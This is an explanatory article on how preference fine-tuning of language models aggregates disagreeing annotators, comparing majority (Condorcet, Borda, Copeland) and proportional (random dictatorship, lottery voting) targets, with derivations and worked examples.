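# Proportional or majority aggregation of annotator preferences in fine-tuned language models

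## The choice between a majority answer and a proportional one

A large language model first learns to produce text from a vast body of writing, and its developer then adjusts it using human judgements of its output. Usually, people called *annotators* read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. Annotators often disagree, so the developer has to settle, on purpose or by default, what the model should learn from their disagreement. One option is to train the model to give the response that wins the comparisons. Another is to train it to give each response about as often as people favour it, so that a view held by a third of annotators appears in about a third of answers. Researchers have argued for both targets, drawing on machine learning and on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual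 preferences combine into collective decisions.

Annotators often disagree. In one of the datasets that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined, two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The tasks differ too much to infer a general rate of disagreement from these figures. Not every split means that two people want different things, since one person's choices can also change between sessions. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response as before in 68% of them.

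### From comparisons to a distribution of answers

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes specialist firms that organise professional annotators to collect comparisons. The firms typically deliver data weekly over six weeks, and a contract of about $500,000 counts as small. The annotators follow detailed written instructions and often mark how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer, though developers have commonly kept only the winner. Some comparisons now come from AI models instead of people, and outsiders do not know the proportions used for the latest systems.

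The next step turns the comparisons into numbers. A *reward model* is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each response to a prompt a single score, and the developer fits it so that its scores predict which response annotators chose. The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(y) for the score of response y. The chance that an annotator prefers y to a rival y′ is then

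P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Each response's chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. If 65 of 100 annotators prefer one response to another, a lead of 0.62 reproduces that split.

The formula has no term for the person choosing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one common truth. A lead of 0.62 could equally describe 100 people who each choose the leading response about 65% of the time, or 65 people who always choose it and 35 who never do.

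The developer then trains the language model itself. A language model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the system draws a response from that distribution each time someone asks. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from the *reference model*, the model before preference training. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes a popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which also learns a policy from the comparisons but does so directly, without a separate reward model.

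A proportional target is possible because a model may answer the same question many thousands of times and can answer differently each time. An election for a single seat can't divide its result this way, since only one person can win even if 45% of voters preferred someone else. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, observe that language models already respond at random. They suggest that on a controversial question fairness might weigh against always giving the same answer, since any one answer leaves something out. However, the variety appears only across many conversations, and someone who asks once sees only one of the possible answers.

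### One hundred annotators and three responses

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose a model can answer that the city should expand them broadly (A), expand them with exemptions (B), or keep current access (C), and that 100 annotators have the following invented rankings.

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
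|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 20 | B | C | A |

A list like this, with the share of people holding each ranking, is a *profile*. Developers rarely see one, because annotators usually compare two responses at a time. A large number of such comparisons would instead reveal the pairwise table. B's total against A, for instance, is 55, the sum of the 35 and the 20 who place B above A.

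| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 55 | 45 |
| C against A | 55 | 45 |
| B against C | 65 | 35 |

One way to choose the model's response is by *first-choice share*, the fraction of the population that ranks a response first. The shares are 45% for A, 20% for B and 35% for C, so A is the *plurality winner*, the response with the largest share. But A loses its pairwise contests with both B and C, and 55 of the 100 annotators rank it last.

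B wins both of its contests, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French philosopher who argued for choosing such a candidate. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda also wanted to count the size of the victories. For annotation, the *Borda score* of a response is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. B's rival is equally likely to be A or C, so its score is the average of 0.55 and 0.65, or 0.60. A and C each score 0.45. The Borda score matters in practice because fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to people who disagree amounts, in idealised conditions, to ranking responses by it.

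| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice share | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Pairwise contests won | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Borda score | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Annotators who rank it last | 55 | 0 | 45 |

So "the majority's answer" is ambiguous. No response is the first choice of more than half the annotators. A has the most first choices, while B has the fewest but wins every head-to-head vote. C could also be called the majority's answer because it wins under ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to their next choice. B drops out, its 20 supporters move to C, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* makes the general point that support from more than 50 percent of voters has a plain meaning when there are two candidates, but several possible meanings when there are three or more.

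The ambiguity can grow if annotators may endorse more than one response. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that for 79% of the prompts in its data, a single-winner target would discard at least one other response that met the same majority threshold.

This pattern also occurs in real elections. In Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022, Nick Begich had the fewest first choices of the three main candidates, with 53,810 against 58,973 for Sarah Palin and 75,799 for Mary Peltola. The ranked-choice count eliminated Begich, and Peltola won. But Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, found from the ballots that voters preferred Begich to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451, and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Begich was therefore the Condorcet winner, yet he came third. Graham-Squire and McCune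 knew of only one other documented American ranked-choice election in which the Condorcet winner lost, so the pattern is rare in elections of that kind. Its rate there can't be used to estimate its rate in language models, because the alternatives are responses a model generates, not candidates whom parties have selected.

In the car-free example, the Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score, but this is not guaranteed. The *Voting Methods* entry gives a case with 21 voters and four candidates in which one candidate beats each of the others head-to-head but has a lower Borda score than its closest rival, which it beats 11 to 10. All 21 voters prefer that rival to one of the other candidates. *Voting Rules* (Procaccia and Singh, 2026) gives a profile of 100 voters and five candidates for which plurality, Borda, Condorcet and ranked-choice voting each produce a different winner.

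There may also be no Condorcet winner. If one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them C, A, B and a third ranks them B, C, A, then two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every response loses to another. Defenders of majority rule can handle such cycles with the maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority comparison.

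A *majority policy* always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one, so it answers B every time on the car-free question. A *proportional policy* gives each response with probability equal to its first-choice share, so it answers A 45% of the time, C 35% and B only 20%, making the majority policy's constant answer its least frequent one. This is equivalent to picking one of the 100 annotators at random and giving that person's favourite response.

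No rule can fully meet both the majority and the proportional target. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a rule which always chooses the Condorcet winner cannot also guarantee some positive probability to every response that somebody ranks first. In the example, a policy that always answers B never gives A, the favourite of 45 annotators. The conflict also arises with only two responses. If 51 people in 100 prefer one of them, a majority policy always gives that response and a proportional policy gives it 51% of the time. If two of those 51 people change their minds, the majority policy switches entirely to the other response, while the proportional policy shifts by two percentage points. A developer can still aim somewhere between the two targets, but the resulting policy will not fully meet either.

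### Three positions and the questions between them

Supporters of proportional aggregation hold that a model should give each answer as often as people favour it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a model generating an opinion 70% of the time if 70% of a population holds it. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model to match survey results in this way. One question asked what priority the US government should give to increasing spending on education. Because 53.8% of respondents called it a top priority, the model's target probability for that answer was 53.8%.

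Supporters of the majority answer hold that a model should give the response that a majority prefers to each alternative, known as the Condorcet winner. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a reward-learning method that ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists and the method's constraints have a solution.

Others reject both options and argue that a system should offer several answers or adapt its answer to the person asking. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies policies that return a set of responses to each prompt, and *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalization. Meeting one of these standards does not show that a model meets another. For example, a model can describe every view on car-free streets in each answer without giving any answer as often as people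 favour it. Wu and Bodhwani therefore call for separate tests of coverage, fidelity to a stated perspective, and how closely the frequencies of a model's answers match people's preferences.

Five questions divide the positions:

1. Do ranking models justify sampling in proportion? The Bradley-Terry formula already speaks of probabilities, and its extension to many responses, the Plackett-Luce model, gives every response a probability of being chosen. Whether a policy ought to answer at those rates is a further question.

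2. Do the comparisons contain the shares that a proportional policy needs? *Whose Gold?* notes that datasets in which several people judge the same items and the labels stay attached to each annotator are scarce. Without such labels, Kim and colleagues show, profiles with different first-choice shares can produce the same pairwise table.

3. Is the disagreement error, or a conflict of preferences? If 35 annotators prefer C because they misread the prompt, it is hard to see why C should get 35% of the answers. If they prefer it because they cannot walk far, the claim is much stronger.

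4. How far does annotating resemble voting? A voter speaks for himself or herself about an outcome that will bind them both, winner's supporter and loser's alike. A paid annotator applies a client's instructions to text that other people will read.

5. Who gains and who loses? Under the majority policy nobody in the example ever receives their last choice, but only 20 annotators receive their first. Under the proportional policy the 45 who favour A receive it 45% of the time, and 35% of the time they receive C, the answer they like least.

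## What standard fine-tuning does when annotators disagree

The usual procedure does not require developers to choose between the majority and proportional targets. They fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the policy against it. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe the result as "a single majoritarian compromise". However, an idealised reward model ranks responses by Borda score, which can place another response above the one that most annotators put first. How often the policy gives the top-ranked response depends on the reference model and on β, the weight of the penalty for diverging from it.

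### Why a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score

The proof needs an idealised setting, which Halpern and colleagues use to isolate the aggregation step. The setting involves a single prompt. For every pair of responses, the developer knows exactly what share of annotators prefers each one. The developer also gives every pair equal weight and may assign any score to any response. Real reward models learn from far fewer comparisons, and one neural network has to score the responses to every prompt.

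Write p(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and σ(t) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The developer looks for the scores that make the comparisons most probable, which means maximising

sum over pairs of [ p(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + p(z, y) · log σ(r(z) − r(y)) ]

At the maximum, no small change to a single score can improve the fit, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Because p(z, y) = 1 − p(y, z), each pair's contribution to the derivative simplifies to p(y, z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)). For every response y, then,

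sum over rivals z of p(y, z) = sum over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side adds up the shares y actually wins, and the right side adds up the shares the fitted model predicts. Dividing the left side by the number of rivals gives y's Borda score. The fit therefore reproduces each response's average win share exactly, even where it mispredicts individual comparisons.

We still need to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. If we count a comparison of y with itself as a tie, both sides increase by one half. The right side is then F(r(y)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. F is the same function for every response and always increases with t, so a response with a larger total on the left than another must also have a larger reward.

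Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that the results followed the Bradley-Terry formula. Anderson and colleagues stated the general link to Borda's ranking in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it in 2024 for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using human comparisons.

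In the car-free example, B has a Borda score of 0.60, and A and C each have 0.45. The fitted rewards are 0 for A, ln 1.5 (about 0.41) for B and 0 for C. Adding the same number to all three rewards would not change the fit.

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| B preferred to A | 55% | 60% |
| B preferred to C | 65% | 60% |
| C preferred to A | 55% | 50% |

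Every prediction is off by five points, but each response's average is exactly right. The reward model also gives C and A equal scores, even though a majority of annotators (55) prefer C to A.

B wins here under both the Borda count and majority rule, but a small change to the profile makes the two rules pick different winners. Suppose 51 annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A is now the first choice of a majority and beats each rival by 51 to 49, so its Borda score is 0.51. B loses narrowly to A but beats C unanimously, which gives it a score of 0.745. The fitted reward for B is about 0.7 higher than the reward for A. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for breadth of acceptability over depth of support. It favours responses that few people strongly oppose over ones that divide people, and critics of Borda's rule have long objected that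 it favours bland options.

A response's score also depends on which other responses it is compared with. Developers usually draw the responses for comparison from the model, so common answers appear more often. If A made up 80% of the responses drawn in the original example, and B and C 10% each, C would score 0.525 and A 0.49 (counting self-comparisons as ties), instead of tying. Near-duplicates of a response can shift the scores in the same way.

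### Majority labels and single labels

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. This discards the margin of the vote, so a 55–45 split and a 65–35 split both enter the data as 100–0.

This changes the voting rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers both procedures with one lemma. If the weights of the two responses add up to the same total in every pair, the fit ranks responses by the sum of their weights. When the weights are shares of annotators, the sum gives the Borda ranking. When the majority's choice has weight 1 and the other response has weight 0, the sum is the number of contests a response wins. Ranking by that number is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. A Condorcet winner wins every contest, so it always comes first. In the car-free example,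 B has two wins, C has one and A has none, so C now ranks above A. In the 51–49 profile, A overtakes B.

The lemma assumes that the best-fitting scores are finite, and with majority labels they often aren't. B's equation would need two probabilities to add up to 2, but no finite lead gives a probability of exactly 1. A bigger lead always fits better, so the scores keep growing until the developer stops training or penalises large scores. A standard penalty on squared scores doesn't change the Copeland ranking, because it only adds another rising term to F. But the size of B's lead then depends on the penalty or the stopping point, and the labels are the same for a bare majority as for a unanimous vote.

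Xiao and colleagues also prove that if exactly one annotator labels each pair, an ordinary fit with no majority vote ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. This seems to contradict the Borda derivation, but it holds because a single label is all or nothing, so adding up shares and counting wins give the same number.

The two results concern different sets of preferences. In the single-label theorem, the Condorcet winner is the response that wins every *recorded* comparison, but the annotators as a whole may prefer another. Suppose a developer independently picks a random annotator to label each of the three car-free pairs. B wins both of its recorded comparisons only 36% of the time (0.55 × 0.65). A wins both of its comparisons 20% of the time and C 19%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle with no winner.

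If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the recorded winner is that person's favourite, which is A with probability 45%, C with 35% and B with 20%. This arrangement is realistic, since Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of an early system for which each labeller ranked four to nine responses.

Which result applies to a real reward model depends on how much the model averages across prompts. A network that memorised every prompt separately would follow whichever annotator labelled each one. But networks share what they learn across prompts, so single labels on many similar prompts can act like many labels on one prompt, and the fit then moves towards the Borda ranking. The single-label theorem is therefore weak evidence that standard training respects majorities. Xiao and colleagues call the property "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of a second annotator.

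### From scores to frequencies

Training then turns these rewards into a policy. For one prompt, the standard objective is to maximise

sum over y of π(y) · r(y) − β · sum over y of π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π(y) is the policy's probability of giving response y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate.

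At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help. That requires r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same number for every response, and solving for π gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation, the shortcut that skips the reward model, has the same ideal solution. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain, it solves this equation for r and substitutes the answer into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z cancels out.

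A policy of this form weights each response by a factor, exp(r/β), that depends on its reward. The factors follow the Borda order, but their sizes depend on β. In the car-free example, the factor is 1 for A and C and 1.5^(1/β) for B.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional target | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Even reference model, β = 1 | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| Even reference model, β = 0.5 | 24% | 53% | 24% |
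| Even reference model, β = 0.1 | 2% | 97% | 2% |
| Reference model at 80/10/10, β = 1 | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| Reference model at 80/10/10, β = 0.1 | 12% | 86% | 2% |
| Majority target | 0% | 100% | 0% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

With an even reference model, standard training produces a policy that gives B at a rate between those of the two targets. A smaller β moves this policy towards the majority policy. A larger β moves it towards the reference model rather than all the way to the proportional policy, so B's share never falls below a third, and A and C always appear equally often although ten more annotators rank A first than rank C first. A suitable reference model could produce the proportional shares, but only by coincidence. In the 51–49 profile, a small β leads to B although a majority of 51 annotators rank A first. At β = 0.1 and with an even reference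 model, the policy gives B more than 99% of the time.

Developers choose β, the strength of the penalty, to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model and to keep its text close to that of a model that already writes well, not to express a view about fairness. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), for example, mainly uses β = 0.1 for direct preference optimisation. A trial on essay feedback at β = 0.2, with a higher learning rate and two passes over the data, gave unstable training and malformed text. In the car-free example, with an even reference model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce B's share of answers from 97% to 79%.

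### When the reference model outweighs the annotators

The two policies in the table with an 80/10/10 reference model use the same rewards as the three with an even one, so at any given β they differ only because of the reference model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this is a bias in the method itself and would remain even if the reward model were perfect.

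Their argument is clearest with two responses. Take only B and C, which split the annotators 65 to 35, and suppose the reward model reproduces that split exactly. After training, the odds of B against C are

(odds in the reference model) × (odds among annotators)^(1/β)

At β = 1, with a reference model that gives both responses equally often, the trained model gives B 65% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If the reference model gives B only 10% of the time, training raises this to 17%. If it gives B 1% of the time, the rate stays below 2% after training, and a response that the reference model never gives stays at zero. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which a minority's preferences have almost no effect on the policy. When the reference model rarely gives the response that most annotators prefer, the same mechanism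 can keep that response rare.

Adjusting β does not solve this. At β = 0.1, fine-tuning the 1% reference model produces B 83% of the time, but fine-tuning an even reference model produces it 99.8% of the time. A developer might find a value that gives 65% on one prompt, but the reference model's odds vary by prompt, so that value won't generally work on others. According to Xiao and colleagues, stopping training early reduces the bias but leaves the training target biased.

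They also considered replacing the KL divergence with other f-divergences, a family of measures of the gap between two distributions. The reference probability still multiplies some function of the reward, so the bias remains. For every f-divergence except KL, that function is also not exponential, and the policy does not match the annotators' split even when β = 1 and the reference model gives each response equal probability. They propose a different regulariser, meant to make the policy match the choice probabilities that the reward model implies.

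Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real reference models are by generating two responses to each prompt with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative probability for the pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. One likely reason is that the two responses differ in length. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one.

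This confirms the mechanism for individual texts but is weaker evidence about opinions. A model can support exemptions for residents in many different wordings, and the chance that it takes that position is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. A wording of one position may be a thousand times less probable than a wording of another, even if the model takes both positions equally often. The frequencies of positions matter more for the choice between a majority and a proportional target.

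### How far training narrows answers in practice

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring positions. For three model families (Gemma, Qwen and Llama), they compared each base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the developer's fine-tuned version. On seven datasets, most of them containing people's answers or ratings, they recorded the probability each model gave to every permitted answer. They then measured how far these probabilities were from the target distribution using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

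Fine-tuning usually made the match much worse. On 1,000 questions from an international opinion survey, the divergence rose from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama. It rose in 20 of the 21 model-dataset pairs. The exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn, which involved no human opinions. Sorensen and colleagues attribute most of the increase to "low-entropy, spiky distributions", in which the model puts nearly all of its probability on one answer. A policy trained with a small β would also produce such distributions.

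Base models are more varied than fine-tuned models but less reliable. Sorensen and colleagues also set 22 tasks with many valid answers and sampled 100 outputs for each. When the prompt contained a description and three examples, base models produced an average of 44 distinct valid answers and fine-tuned models 21. When it contained only the description, base models averaged 6 and fine-tuned models 12, because base models seldom produced anything valid.

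These comparisons start from the base model, so they cannot show how much of the narrowing comes from preference training. Developers normally train a model on example answers first, and the resulting model usually serves as the reference model for preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the stages separately in Olmo 3, a model family whose developer publishes the intermediate versions. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. Olmo 3's Think models are trained to reason at length before answering, while its Instruct models answer directly. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

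| Line | Example answers | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In both lines, the largest loss came during training on examples, before preference optimisation. Preference optimisation caused another large loss only in the Instruct line, which had more left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues link the Think line's early drop to its examples, which came from just two other models. The preference stage is a poor test of how training handles disagreement between people, since part of its data came from AI judges. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded checkable answers and had no KL penalty. The results still matter for the formula above because they suggest that the reference model has often narrowed before training on annotators' comparisons begins.

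Some of this narrowing is welcome because it removes wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers. Lost variety among correct answers made up 83% of the drop in diversity on an instruction-following test, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one programming test. The same separation is not possible for questions of value, which have no answer key. On PRISM, a collection that includes conversations on contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of its diversity. Its outputs still often contradicted one another, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected a real range of views or incoherence. They also could not determine which perspectives had disappeared, so the measurements do not show whether training favours a compromise like B or a divisive favourite like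 A.

The best-known evidence of uniform output is harder to interpret. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for 50 responses each to 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8, on a scale where unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave strikingly similar answers. The main comparison is not between base and fine-tuned models, so it cannot show that preference training caused the similarity. Their finding about reward models is more relevant to disagreement. These models tracked human ratings less well on responses of similar quality that divided the annotators.

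Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated responses are too easy a comparison. When they paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed the 0.8 mark. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but neither team collected human answers to measure how much people would repeat one another. Schaeffer and colleagues did find heavy concentration in one of the original examples, where 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models compared time to a river.

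They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so users can still get some of the rarer answers if they know to ask for them. Users who ask the question plainly get answers at the frequencies set by training. Karouzos and colleagues had instead tried switching off the Think models' reasoning, which recovered almost none of the lost diversity.

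## The case for matching the spread of preferences

The proportional policy corresponds to a voting rule that social choice theorists call *random dictatorship*. Every voter ranks the alternatives, an official draws one ballot at random, and the first choice on that ballot wins. The rule is called a dictatorship because one voter decides alone, but every voter is equally likely to be chosen. On the car-free question, it selects A 45% of the time, C 35% and B 20%, the same proportions as the proportional policy. The arguments for random dictatorship therefore also apply to the proportional policy, provided they still hold when the voters are annotators and the outcome is a stream of text.

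### Why one random ballot keeps voters honest

The best-known result about this rule, from Gibbard's (1977) *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, concerns whether voters can gain by lying. It covers every rule that takes strict rankings (no ties) and gives each alternative a probability of winning. Such a rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can gain expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever the other voters submit and whichever utilities fit the voter's true ranking.

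Gibbard proved that any strategy-proof rule is a probability mixture of rules that are each either *unilateral*, where only one voter's ballot can affect the outcome, or *duple*, where only two alternatives, fixed beforehand, can ever win. Conversely, a mixture of such rules is strategy-proof if each rule also meets two conditions. Moving an alternative up a ballot must never lower its chance of winning, and reordering the alternatives at the top of a ballot must not change their combined chance of winning.

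Requiring efficiency excludes more rules. A rule is efficient if it gives no chance to any alternative that every voter ranks below the same other alternative. With at least three alternatives, an efficient, strategy-proof rule must be a mixture of dictatorships, a corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. If the rule also treats all voters alike, each must have the same chance of being dictator, which leaves only random dictatorship, as Brandt explains in *Rolling the Dice* (2017), a survey of voting rules that use chance.

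Honesty is safe under this rule because a voter's ballot matters only if the official draws it. Its first choice then wins, so the voter should put their real favourite first.

The efficiency condition matters because there are other rules under which voters can't gain by lying. In one of Gibbard's examples, an official draws two alternatives at random and the voters choose between them by majority. On the car-free question, B would win two times in three and C one time in three. This rule fails the efficiency condition because the official may draw two alternatives that everyone ranks below a third.

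A majority policy offers no such protection. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's theorem rules out any strategy-proof rule that always picks the Condorcet winner. Suppose the 35 annotators who favour C falsely rank B last. A now beats B by 80 to 20, B still beats C, and C still beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery then selects C 60% of the time, A 30% and B 10%. On a scale where A is worth 0 and C is worth 1 to these annotators, the lie benefits those who value B at less than two thirds.

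Under random dictatorship the same lie would change nothing, and no lie by these 35 could raise C above 35%. Kim and colleagues formalise this kind of limit as an axiom that caps the probability a group can secure for its favourite by misreporting. Random dictatorship meets the axiom in its strictest form, where the cap equals the group's share of the population. None of this shows whether paid annotators would ever plan such a lie.

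The theorem supports proportional answers less than it may seem to. When there are only two responses, majority voting is also strategy-proof, so the aim of getting honest votes gives no reason to prefer the proportional policy. Annotators may also find two responses equally good, but random dictatorship requires each voter to have a single favourite. The usual extension draws further voters to break the first voter's ties. Brandt reports that truth-telling remains safe under this extension, but that it can select a lottery even when another would be better for some voters and worse for none. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) deals with this problem, which no extension that treats voters and alternatives impartially can fully avoid.

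Gibbard listed random dictatorship among his "unattractive examples" and judged all such mixtures "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". He took the theorem to show how much a community must give up to rule out manipulation. People who favour random dictatorship for its own sake usually argue that it is fair.

### Equal chances and permanent minorities

In 1990 the philosopher John Broome argued that fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to the strength of those claims. When the good cannot be divided, a weighted lottery can give each claimant a chance of receiving it instead of a share. Saunders (2010) applies similar reasoning to collective decisions in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* and calls the approach *lottery voting*.

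Saunders imagines a society in which three quarters of the people are "economizers", who always want the cheaper policy, and one quarter are "aesthetes", who will pay for beauty and clean air. The two groups disagree about four decisions. Majority rule gives the economizers all four, which seems unfair. Tossing a coin for each decision would give the aesthetes two on average, which also seems unfair because they are only a quarter of the population. Drawing a ballot at random for each decision gives them one on average.

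Lottery voting treats people equally by giving each person the same chance of deciding. In the car-free example, each of the 100 annotators has a 1% chance of determining the answer, whichever response they favour. A's supporters get their way more often than C's only because there are more of them. Every additional person also changes the odds. If a 101st annotator joined and favoured C, C's share of the answers would rise from 35% to 35.6%, whereas a majority policy would still answer B every time.

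Saunders's strongest argument concerns minorities that always lose. If five people in a group of nine vote together on everything, the other four can never influence the outcome. He also answers the argument that majority rule lets the most people live by their own choices. If eight people split five to three on each of eight decisions, majority rule satisfies the same five people every time, for a total of 40 satisfied choices. If each side instead wins in proportion to its size, the total falls to 34, but everyone gets their way at least three times.

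That loss matters, and Broome's idea of fairness cannot show whether it is worth accepting. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that, for Broome, fairness is perfectly achieved when all the candidates receive the same amount of a good, even if that amount is none. His account compares how people fare relative to one another, so deciding how much satisfaction to give up for fairness requires a further judgement.

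The loss depends on the split. If a share p of people favour the more popular of two responses, a majority policy gives a random person their favourite with probability p. A proportional policy does so with probability p² + (1 − p)². In Brandt's example, where two people disagree with one, these probabilities are 67% and 56%. The gap is widest at 75% and 62.5%, when people split 75 to 25, as the economizers and aesthetes do.

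Saunders thinks majority rule is fair, and probably better than lottery voting, when majorities change from one issue to the next, since most people can then expect to win more often than they lose. He considers lottery voting, his own proposal, most suitable for conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible, and less suitable for disputes about facts.

His condition matters for language models too. If the same annotators are in the minority on car-free streets, school spending and policing, a majority policy leaves out their favourite answers every time. If different annotators lose on each question, their complaint of being excluded is much weaker. A developer can tell the two cases apart only if the data record who made each comparison.

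### From seats in an assembly to shares of answers

The term lottery voting comes from *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984), which proposed electing legislatures by drawing one ballot in each district and seating the candidate it names. A single district might elect someone with little support, but over many districts the law of averages makes the assembly resemble the electorate. In a legislature of 100 seats, a slate of candidates backed by 5% of voters in every district would have about a 90% chance of winning between two and eight seats, and a less than 0.6% chance of winning none.

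Amar thought the method workable only for choosing representatives, who would then decide policy together. He did not want a single draw to settle an issue. His averaging argument also applies to a model that answers the same question many times, so the proportional policy reproduces the composition of his assembly. It does not reproduce the assembly's deliberation, because the model's answers to different users are never combined through a process like the legislators' meeting, bargaining and voting.

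Social choice theorists have also defined proportionality without a lottery. *Proportional Representation in Artificial Intelligence* (Fazli and Alipour, 2026) gives the basic principle for elections in which n voters choose a committee of k winners: a group of at least n/k like-minded voters deserves one place, and a group ℓ times as large deserves ℓ places. In 2015 Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced a minimal version, which they called *justified representation*, for voters who mark every candidate they approve of. It requires that in any group of at least n/k voters who all approve of the same candidate, at least one voter approves of someone on the committee.

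With 100 annotators and five places, 20 like-minded people deserve a place. If annotators approve only of their first choice, the supporters of A, B and C each deserve one. A's 45 supporters are enough for two, but stronger versions of the principle grant the second place only if all 45 also approve of another response. A committee of distinct responses can therefore ensure that A, B and C all appear, but it poorly reflects the difference between 45% and 35% support. Conitzer and colleagues place committee rules between rules that pick one winner and rules that return probabilities.

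*Portioning* divides something continuous, such as a budget or the hours in a day, among alternatives that people rank differently. For example, three groups sharing a hall might split its opening hours 45, 35 and 20, without any use of chance. Stéphane Airiau and colleagues have studied the problem for voters who submit rankings. Brandt notes that the probabilities a voting rule returns can also be read as shares of time or money.

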